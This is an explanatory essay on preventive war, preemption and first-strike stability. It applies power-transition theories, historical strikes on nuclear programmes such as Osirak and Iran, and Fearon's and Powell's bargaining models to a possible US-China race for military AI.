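# Preventive war and first-strike stability when AI-enabled military capabilities are involved

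## What preventive war, preemption and first-strike stability mean

Scholars of preventive war and first-strike stability study when a state will fight now and when it will wait. Since Thucydides, the Greek historian of the Peloponnesian War, writers on war have held that states grow at uneven rates and that a state may attack a rival to avoid being overtaken, an idea the political scientist Graham Allison popularised as the "Thucydides trap". Another idea, mostly from the nuclear age, is that a state in a crisis may attack because it expects to be attacked and thinks the side that strikes first will fare better. Both ideas matter again now that governments look to artificial intelligence (AI) for military power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build the most capable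 AI would make the balance of power harder to read and raise fears that it was shifting, and that both effects could be severely destabilising.

### Fighting sooner and striking first

Preventive war is a war that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it over the coming years. Preemption is an attack that a state makes because it believes the other side will strike within days or hours. *Striking First*, a 2006 study that the American research non-profit RAND prepared for the US Air Force, attributes preemption to the desire to "strike first rather than second" and prevention to the desire to "fight sooner rather than later".

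The usual example of preemption is the Six-Day War of 1967, which Israel began by attacking Egypt to forestall a coordinated assault by its Arab neighbours. Germany in 1914 is an example of preventive thinking. Its leaders believed that rapid industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, and they expected Austria-Hungary, their one major ally, to keep weakening. They also thought a general European war was inevitable, so it seemed better to fight it in 1914 than later.

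A state that fears an attack some years away gains little by preempting now, because it can wait and preempt later if the danger has not passed. A declining state cannot wait in the same way, since each year of delay makes the eventual war harder to win. But as RAND points out, a war that is years away is seldom inevitable, because much may happen in the meantime to avert it. The weakness in any case for preventive war is that the attacker accepts a certain war to avoid an uncertain one. To preempt, a government needs warning, such as troops on the move or crews fuelling missiles, whereas to justify preventive war it needs a forecast of how strong the rival will become and what the rival will do with that strength.

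Real cases often fall between prevention and preemption. RAND treats the two as ends of a continuum, which it calls "anticipatory attack". The US Defense Department's definition of preemption requires "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack, but RAND considers that definition too narrow for analysis. A state that attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is likely is still preempting, whether or not its attack is legal.

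International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, so governments have good reason to call their attacks preemptive. The George W. Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy used "preemption" for strikes against threats that were not yet imminent, and the US and British governments later described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemptive. By the older definitions, the invasion was a preventive war, because Iraq did not seem about to attack. Neither term covers a commander's surprise attack within a war already under way, which RAND calls "operational preemption".

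### Power shifts and the choice to wait

Preventive war stems from a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a war. For example, a country that builds its first nuclear weapon shifts power against a neighbour that has none. Gaining or losing an ally can also shift power, as can economic growth, though more slowly.

The rising side draws the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. Deferral is a rising state's choice to avoid conflict now because it expects to be stronger later. A country that will have twice as many warships in ten years has good reason to leave a quarrel over an island alone until then. In the extreme case, the rising state waits for escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of violence a conflict might reach. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn introduced the term, according to the American defence and foreign policy publication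 War on the Rocks. The idea is that a rival facing superior force at each level will expect to lose if it escalates further, and so will not do so.

Kahn pictured the levels of escalation as rungs on a ladder. His book *On Escalation* (1965) listed 44, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a later monograph on managing escalation, defines escalation dominance more loosely, as the ability to escalate in ways that hurt the adversary while the adversary cannot usefully do the same. NATO came close to this against Serbia in its 1999 air campaign. Even this looser form of dominance is rare, because a much weaker enemy can still turn to irregular warfare or use its own citizens as human shields.

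### Fear between states that want no war

Two states can frighten each other even if neither is in decline or wants to expand. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and stop German trade, whether or not Britain intended to.

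Uncertainty about the future makes the problem worse. Jervis wrote in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state that is sure of a rival's peaceful intentions today cannot ignore the chance that the rival will turn aggressive later, and cannot credibly guarantee that it will stay peaceful itself. Bargaining theorists call this inability to guarantee future behavior a commitment problem, and it is central to their explanations of preventive war.

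The dilemma is sharper when the two sides are more vulnerable. Jervis observed that a state that no surprise attack can destroy has a margin of time and error, and need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace. Nuclear powers get that margin from second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A missile submarine on patrol provides it, because its crew can still fire after an attacker has destroyed every bomber and missile on land. An attacker hopes for a disarming strike, which removes the other side's ability to retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in 1958, objected to the habit of judging deterrence by the number of weapons on each side. Deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack, so even a large force may fail to deter if the enemy can destroy it in one blow.

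First-strike stability is the condition in which neither nuclear-armed side would gain enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Two states have it if they keep most of their warheads on submarines at sea, but not if their missiles are so exposed that either side could destroy the other's in an opening salvo. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked being struck first.

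Kent and colleagues considered first-strike stability a more demanding test than deterrence. Ordinary deterrence requires only that attack look worse than peace. In a grave crisis, peace may no longer seem available, and leaders then compare striking first with striking second. By Kent and colleagues' definition, stability exists if neither superpower *perceives* the other as motivated to strike first. A government content with the status quo may still strike first if it believes its rival is about to, and the rival may be preparing to strike only because it believes the same.

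### Three things called military AI

AI-enabled military capabilities are weapons, sensors, cyber tools, and planning and intelligence systems whose performance depends on AI. The phrase covers systems that armed forces use today, systems that might one day threaten nuclear forces, and a general-purpose technology that may transform military research. An argument about one of these often gives little support to claims about another.

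Armed forces already use AI to propose targets, sort intelligence, guide drones and find weaknesses in computer networks. These are mostly narrow systems, which work only within a particular domain. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Burdette and colleagues at RAND considered four contests that AI could tilt: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. Their preliminary assessment does not find that AI simply favours the attacker. They suggest that the US military look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", the practice of leaving decisions to subordinate commanders.

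Tools like these can shift the conventional balance, though probably gradually. They may affect preemption more sharply, because a state preempts when it believes an attack is coming. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes two ways automation could start a conflict that nobody chose: automated border patrols might fire on one another by accident, or a conflict-prediction system might falsely warn of an imminent attack. A government that trusted the false warning would believe it had the classic reason to preempt.

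AI that could weaken nuclear retaliation affects second-strike capability and therefore first-strike stability. Better analysis of sensor data might reveal submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding, and AI-assisted cyber attacks might cut a government off from its own nuclear forces. Opinion is divided on whether this could work. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument Rendall and colleagues report, holds that states could take countermeasures that even an AI far beyond human ability would struggle to overcome. Even if Fearon is right, states that wrongly expect a disarming strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues note. This follows if stability depends on what each side perceives. The same technology could also create a motive for preventive war, because a state that expects its submarines to become detectable in five years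 has a reason to fight now, even without a crisis.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade and a few maintain that it has already arrived. The speed at which its owner could invent new weapons would matter more militarily than any single weapon. Clarke and Whittlestone reasoned that if software could do the work of scientists, people could copy it easily and run many experiments in parallel at all hours. Some of that work would go into improving AI itself, so each generation of systems might help to build a better one, a process known as an "intelligence explosion". The first state to reach that stage might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

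That would be an extremely large and fast power shift. The state that expected to lose the race would have a motive for preventive war, while the state that expected to win would have a motive to put off war. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that governments would attack on such grounds, among them that superintelligent AI is still only theoretical and that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but they do not rule it out.

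AGI would also make it harder to distinguish preventive war from preemption by whether the threat is years or days away. If a rival might gain a decisive advantage within months, a government would have to decide within weeks whether to strike, under the pressure normally associated with preemption, even though no attack on it was imminent. Such a strike would still be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast of the future balance of power and not on signs of an imminent attack.

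### Why AI is unlike a missile

Most of these concepts developed around fleets, armies, bombers and missiles, which one state can watch another build. An AI system is software, which its owner can copy, alter or move to other computers without a satellite detecting it. Satellites can photograph data centres, the large buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, but analysts can learn little from the images about the programs inside. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that even direct assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and may go to war with each expecting to win.

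AI also has both civilian and military uses. Clarke and Whittlestone class it as a potential general purpose technology, meaning one that, like the steam engine or electricity, spreads very widely, prompts further inventions and leaves much room for improvement. A missile has almost no civilian use, while AI that speeds up biology could help a drug company and could also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. This sharpens the security dilemma, because a country that builds data centres for its economy also adds to its military potential, whether or not it means to, as Britain did when it built a navy to protect its trade.

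The mix of military and civilian uses also affects the choice to attack. Software depends on chips, factories and data centres, which can be physically attacked. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested that AI could make war more tempting by lowering the cost of offensive action, since an attacker might do substantial harm by hitting data centres alone. But those data centres may also serve the rival's banks and hospitals, and copies of the software may survive elsewhere.

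## What theories of rising powers claim, and what the record shows

Scholars have drawn several theories from the history of rising and declining powers. All treat a shift in power as dangerous, but they differ on which side attacks and when.

### Who attacks, and when

Thucydides thought the main cause of the Peloponnesian War was the fear that Sparta, the established power, felt as Athens grew stronger. Athens had also quarrelled with Sparta's allies over the cities of Corcyra and Potidaea and over an Athenian trade ban against Megara, but he considered these disputes less important. In his account, King Archidamus advised the Spartans to spend two or three years gathering money, ships and allies before they fought, but an official named Sthenelaidas persuaded them not to wait. The Spartan assembly voted in 432 BC that Athens had broken the peace.

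The political scientist A. F. K. Organski expected the rising state, rather than the leading one, to attack. In *World Politics* (1958), the book that founded power transition theory, he argued that equality between states makes war more likely, whereas older writers on the balance of power had held that it keeps the peace. He pictured the international system as a hierarchy in which the strongest state sets rules that suit itself and its friends. While that state is far ahead, nobody fights over the rules, because the weaker states would lose and the leader already has what it wants. The danger comes when a rising state has become about as strong as the leader and resents the rules, because it then has a fair chance of winning a war to overturn them. A rising state that is content with the rules has no reason to do so.

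Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980), measuring power by gross national product. Among the strongest contenders, they found major wars only where one state overtook another, and in about half of those cases. The test also changed the prediction about timing, because Organski had first expected the challenger to attack shortly before it drew level, but the wars in the data came afterwards.

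In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy argued that the original theory did not explain why a rising state would attack while it was still weaker, when waiting would improve its chances. He focused on the declining state, and treated prevention as a motive that can be present in many wars, usually alongside others, rather than as a separate kind of war. The motive grows stronger when leaders expect a steep decline, think a later war is likely, and have a much better chance of winning now than they will later. It also depends on how willing they are to take risks. A country can decline a long way without feeling much of this motive if it expects good relations with its successor, as Britain did with the United States around 1900.

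Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the likely attacker is the dominant military power, once it believes that its decline will be deep and inevitable. In his theory, a shallow decline does not justify the risk of a great war, and a state that can recover through reform or new alliances will try those first. Copeland distinguishes military power from economic power and "potential power", meaning the population, land and resources that a state could later turn into strength. The most dangerous state leads in military power but trails in economic and potential power, because its leaders can foresee what a richer or more populous rival will eventually build. When there are several great powers, a declining state can risk attacking only if it is much stronger than each of the others, since it may have to fight them all. When there are only two, it might attack even if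 it is no stronger than its rival.

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued that a rising power is most dangerous when its rise stalls. In their account, years of fast growth give a country large ambitions and the armed forces to pursue them. When growth then slows and worried neighbours band together, the country's leaders conclude that they must take what they can before their chance disappears. One of their examples is Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off its oil, Japan's planners saw their fuel running down while American shipyards built a much larger navy. Brands and Beckley thought China was approaching a similar point and that the danger would be greatest in the 2020s.

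These theories identify different dangers in relations between the United States and China. For Organski, the danger is a resentful China as it approaches equality. For Copeland, it is the United States, if Americans come to think their decline is irreversible. Brands and Beckley see a danger from China, and soon, if its attempt to catch up seems to be failing. Slower Chinese growth is therefore reassuring on Organski's theory but alarming on Brands and Beckley's.

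### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison's "Thucydides trap" leaves open which side attacks. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a project he led at Harvard, lists sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s.

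The early cases differ a good deal. In the 1520s the ruling power attacked when Francis I of France, who feared encirclement by the rising Habsburgs, pressed his allies to invade Habsburg lands. In 1630 the attacker was the rising power, Sweden. Gustavus Adolphus landed in Germany after telling his parliament it was best to act "pre-emptively" against the Habsburgs, who were building a Baltic fleet that their general Wallenstein regarded as purely defensive. Portugal and Spain avoided war partly because neither could afford one and partly because both feared the pope, who could excommunicate a king. In 1494 they agreed to divide the newly discovered lands between them. Because the list counts an attack by either side in the same way, its twelve wars don't support Copeland over Organski or the reverse.

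Critics have objected to the list itself. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, an essay on his own blog, Hanania argues that the terms are unclear, that the cases may reflect biased selection, and that Allison leaves out other causes of war. He points out that a naive reader would take twelve wars in sixteen cases to mean a 75 per cent chance of war between the United States and China. That figure depends heavily on what counts as one case. The list counts forty years of intermittent fighting between the Habsburgs and France as a single war. A case that covers a century also leaves far more time for war to break out than one that covers a decade.

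The coding is also open to question. Japan is listed as the rising challenger to the United States before 1941, although its economy was a fraction of the size of the American one and it was in no position to displace the United States globally. A consistent measure of power would help settle such doubts, but the researchers chose and classified the sixteen cases before completing one. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page describes the project as still assembling its "yardsticks of national power".

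Allison has answered several of these points in an appendix to his book *Destined for War* (2017) and on the project's website. He denies having claimed that war is inevitable, and offers the four peaceful cases as evidence that statesmen can avoid it. He answers the charge of selection by saying that the project tried to include every case since 1500 that met its definition, not a sample. He concedes that sixteen cases are too few for statistical laws and says he never meant to offer any. That last answer is fair, but it means that nobody should treat the figure of twelve wars in sixteen cases as a probability.

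Classicists and historians also object to Allison's use of Thucydides. Allison relies on the sentence that blames the war on "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta". Many English translations say that these made war "inevitable", but the Greek is closer to saying that they compelled the Spartans to fight. The historian Donald Kagan argued in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969) that Athenian power had not been growing in the years before the crisis, and that leaders on both sides blundered into a war they could have avoided. If Kagan is right, the Peloponnesian War fits Allison's theory poorly, though his general claim could still be true.

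The phrase has nevertheless entered diplomacy. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, has used it since at least 2014, according to NDTV's *Xi Aims To Overcome 'Thucydides Trap' In Talks With Trump*. On 14 May 2026, in Beijing, he asked Donald Trump whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Trump took the question as a remark about American decline. In a post quoted by Bernama (2026), he wrote that Xi had "very elegantly" called the United States a declining nation and was right, but only about the years of Joe Biden's presidency. The ministry's account contains no such remark by Xi. An article in New Lines Magazine argues that the phrase serves China's interests because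 it casts China as the rising power.

Xi returned to the subject at the White House on 24 September. ANI's *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026) reports him saying that the trap "can be overcome". He also asked for regular talks between the two armed forces and better ways to communicate in a crisis, and called for AI to remain "always under human control". The speech appears in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). His remarks bear on Levy's and Copeland's arguments, which depend on what leaders expect, though they are not evidence that the theory is true. A president who believes that his country's decline is over has less motive for preventive war than one who thinks it has just begun.

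### How often fear has led to war

Preemptive wars seem to be very rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. He found that the attackers in those three had other motives as well. Reiter's explanation is that the political harm from striking first often outweighs the military gain. In October 1973, for example, Israel's government had a few hours' warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack and decided not to strike first, largely because it feared losing American support.

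Reiter's count shows that fear of imminent attack seldom starts a war by itself. It is less informative about nuclear crises, where the gain from striking first might be far larger than in any of his cases. The count might also be low because governments saw the danger and kept their forces out of situations where it would arise.

Scholars don't agree on how many wars were preventive, and any count depends on how large a role the preventive motive must play for a war to qualify. Copeland sees fear of decline behind most of the great wars, while Organski and Kugler attribute the same wars to rising challengers. Germany in 1914 can support either argument, because it was catching up with Britain and feared that Russia would overtake it.

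Attacks on nuclear programmes are a narrower test of these theories, since a first nuclear weapon is a large power shift that outsiders can sometimes see coming. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Counting only actual attacks would have left out governments that planned a strike and then held back. A state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the other country before, if their foreign policy interests were very different, or if the other country was highly autocratic. The power shift alone therefore does not explain the choice of target. The United States did not bomb the British or French programmes, though both countries were acquiring nuclear weapons.

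### China, Iraq and Iran

American officials debated from 1960 to 1964 whether to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger, and his officials looked at sabotage, air strikes and raids by Nationalist Chinese troops from Taiwan. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would join or tolerate an attack, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

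Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought that a few Chinese bombs would barely change the balance of power, that American intelligence might not have found every important site, and that China could rebuild whatever it lost. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had misjudged China's progress and had expected a plutonium device, but the bomb used enriched uranium. The war that Kennedy feared did not follow, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

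On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before its operators had loaded the fuel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin called the raid self-defence. He said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

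The raid wrecked the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is disputed. Supporters believe it set Saddam Hussein back by years. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material and that the attack pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme. Foreign governments understood the scale of that programme only when inspectors gained access to it after the 1991 Gulf War.

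The attacks on Iran were much larger. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have built a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months, and his defence minister called the attack preemptive. Trump said the American aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. By the older definitions this was a preventive attack, because neither government claimed that Iran was about to use a nuclear weapon. Iran denied having decided to build one, and the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress in March that American agencies did not think it was building one.

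The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was inside a tunnel network that the attackers had hit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

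Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still could not account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that the more enriched stock was at 60 per cent, while a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June that the "widespread impression" was that this stock had stayed near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, but that is not evidence that Iran has done so.

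The 2025 strikes on Iran did not remove the motive for another attack. A second war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended. Trump has long described its purpose as preventing Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but negotiations on limits to Iran's nuclear work never began, and on 12 November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal.

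The strikes reduced what outsiders know about Iran's nuclear programme. Before June 2025 IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily, and since then Iran has kept them out of every site that was bombed. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void that November, according to the Persian text of the agency's latest report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that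 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's board meeting on 19 November. Each position makes some sense, but together they leave the attackers with less information about a programme they still fear, and that uncertainty could become a reason to attack again.

### What carries over to AI

Under theories of rising powers, either the United States or China could be the attacker in an AI race. If American officials expected Chinese AI to overtake theirs for good, the United States would resemble Copeland's declining leader. If the American lead kept growing, Organski's theory would imply peace, since a weaker challenger has little chance of winning, but Brands and Beckley's would imply trouble from China, whose leaders might see their years of catching up coming to an end. The historical record does not show whether Organski or Brands and Beckley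 are right.

The theories also offer little help in predicting when power will shift. Organski and Kugler could use national accounts, which change slowly, to find the year one country overtook another, but an advance in AI might alter a country's military prospects well before it affected gross national product. Nuclear programmes are a closer comparison because they can shift power within a few years. However, they have physical milestones, such as the loading of a reactor, which Israel used to set its deadline in 1981. AI development has no milestone as easy to see from outside. Outsiders can misjudge even nuclear programmes, as American analysts did with China's first bomb despite having satellite photographs of the sites.

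If Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings about nuclear programmes carry over to AI, an old enemy without nuclear weapons would run a greater risk of attack over its AI programme than China would. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and neither did Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which is one reason Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would attack the other. They add, however, that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and might do so again if a rival seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage.

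States also start wars because they are confident of winning, which theories of decline do not cover. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often believe a new technology will bring them a quick and fairly easy victory. Its examples include the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the Bush administration put its hopes in precision weapons. It warns that a state with a partial lead in AI could make the same mistake, particularly if the lead seemed to offer a fast way to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders.

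An attack on an AI programme could also leave the attacker even less certain of the result than the attacks on Iran did. Inspectors know how much uranium they are looking for, but an attacker might not know how many copies of a rival's software there were.

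## Why a declining state may attack before the balance shifts

Theories of rising powers explain why a shift in power might make war attractive to one side, but not why the two governments fail to reach a settlement that would spare both the losses of war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats that failure as the central puzzle about war, and much later work on preventive war starts from his answer.

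### Why a bargain should exist

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Both know that the stronger one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each would suffer losses worth 10 whoever wins. Fighting is worth 50 to the stronger state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker one (40 minus 10). Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would. Fearon showed that such a range exists under broad conditions, because war destroys something the two sides could have shared.

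Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits both sides collapses because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these are commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the deaths and damage of fighting, but neither can trust the other to accept a losing draw.

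Powell added that ignorance cannot explain every war. In 1939 British ministers learned more about Hitler's aims and became less willing to settle with him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

### Why the rising state's promise fails

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states dispute a prize, such as the revenue of a province, that is worth 1 every year indefinitely. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both states value next year's prize at a fraction *d* of this year's, known as the discount factor, so keeping the prize forever is worth 1/(1 − *d*). War costs the declining state a one-off amount *c*. Its chance of winning is *p₁* this year and falls to *p₂* from next year on.

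If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

*p₁*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

If it waits, the most its rival can hand over this year is the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year the rival is stronger and will concede only enough to make the declining state accept peace, which is what war would then be worth to it. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + *d* × [*p₂*/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

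The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition for war:

*p₁* − *d* × *p₂* > (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² × *c*

Fearon wrote the same condition in terms of the rising state's chance of winning. The left side is larger when the declining state's chance of winning falls further. On the right, (1 − *d*) reflects the most that the rising state can concede this year. The cost of war has little effect on the condition because the declining state bears that cost if it fights, and if it waits, the rising state offers it less, knowing that it wants to avoid that cost.

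Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 in total, *c* is 2, and *p₁* is 0.6. The right side of the condition is then 0.12. If the declining state's chance falls to 0.50 in one year, the left side is 0.15 and the state attacks. If its chance falls only to 0.55, the left side is 0.105 and it accepts peace, as it also does if the full ten-point fall takes two years.

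| Fall in the chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Present value of the later peace | Share of this year's prize needed to prevent war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.50 in one year | 4.00 | 2.70 | 1.30 | War |
| 0.60 to 0.55 in one year | 4.00 | 3.15 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 0.60 to 0.50 over two years: first year | 4.00 | 3.15 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 0.60 to 0.50 over two years: second year | 3.50 | 2.70 | 0.80 | Peace |

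In the first row, the rival would have to concede 1.30 this year, but the year's whole prize is worth only 1. If the same fall takes two years, the rival can split the concession into two parts, each smaller than the year's prize. The speed of the fall matters as much as its size because the rival can make reliable concessions only while it is still weak.

Even in the first row, both states would prefer some deal to war. If they split the prize equally for ever, each would receive 5. War now would give the declining state 4 and the rival 2, assuming the rival also lost 2 by fighting. But next year the rival could demand 0.7 of the prize, and the declining state would accept the remaining 0.3, because fighting would by then bring it no more than that. Both governments can foresee this today, so the rival's promise of an equal split is not credible. Fearon noted that the declining state cannot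 commit itself either. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than give in to larger demands, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack now.

### Fear of the later peace

In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. The model contains no later war, whereas Jack Levy thought the preventive motive grew stronger when leaders expected one. Fearon's example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to extract concessions from a country that depended on imports.

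Fearon read German and Austrian fears of Russia before 1914 in the same way. A stronger Russia might never have attacked either country, but it could have pressed its interests in the Balkans harder, and Austria-Hungary might not have survived that. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed the promise. Fearon did not think this logic alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thought it made them more willing to risk war.

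The argument holds even if neither government has bad intentions, each understands the other perfectly, and both know that the other would prefer to avoid war. A new leader in the rising state, or a sincere speech by the current one, does little to solve the problem, because any leader would be tempted to use the extra bargaining power.

### How hard a bargain the rising state drives

Fearon's condition assumes that the rising state will later take everything it can. Powell looked for cases in which war would follow even if the declining state kept all the gains from peace. He found that bargaining must fail when the shift in power during one period exceeds the "bargaining surplus", which is the total value of the prize minus what the two sides could together secure by fighting.

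In the illustration, Fearon's assumption implies that the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will drop from 0.60 to below about 0.53 in a year. If each side loses 2 by fighting, Powell's test requires a drop to below about 0.13. Between those figures, the outcome depends on how much the rising state would leave to its rival. Ordinary shifts in power leave the chance in that middle range or above it, so they make war possible but not unavoidable, while a decisive strategic advantage would push the chance below 0.13.

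Powell also showed that preemption works in a similar way. A state that forgoes a surprise attack gives its rival the chance to make one, which immediately shifts power towards the rival. Suppose each side would win 60 per cent of the time if it struck first and 40 per cent if it struck second, and that war would cost each of them 5 per cent of the prize. Striking first raises a state's chance of winning by 20 points, which is more than the combined cost of 10, so no division of the prize would remove both sides' temptation to attack. Fearon doubted that this had ever caused a war by itself. Europe's powers had been at peace with the same weapons until July 1914, when the advantage of striking first narrowed the range of deals both sides would accept in a dispute that had other causes.

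### What nuclear weapons change

Large enough losses from war can outweigh any decline in power. In the illustration, if the declining state's losses from war are 5 instead of 2, fighting now is worth only 1, which its rival can match with this year's prize alone. With losses above 5, no decline makes an attack worthwhile, provided the later peace is worth at least zero. A nuclear exchange would surely cause losses far greater than the value of five years of almost any prize.

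Powell's version leads to a similar conclusion. He assumed that war permanently destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over, and that the declining state makes the offers. When both sides care a great deal about the future, war is certain if the shift in power, multiplied by the share that survives the war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory is not enough.

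Nuclear weapons restrain preventive war only as far as the attacker expects someone to use them. Suppose a nuclear exchange would bring the attacker losses of 50 and a conventional war losses of 2. In the illustration, a 7 per cent chance that the war turns nuclear is then enough to prevent the attack. But a government that believes it can strike without nuclear retaliation may put the chance at 1 per cent and attack.

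How much a government values the later peace also matters, and deterrence is weakest when it believes it has nothing left to lose by fighting. If it thinks defeat in an AI race would mean occupation or the end of its state, it may value that peace at far less than zero. If it valued that peace at −10 and thought it would have no chance of winning a war next year, it would prefer to fight now as long as its losses from the war were below 14.

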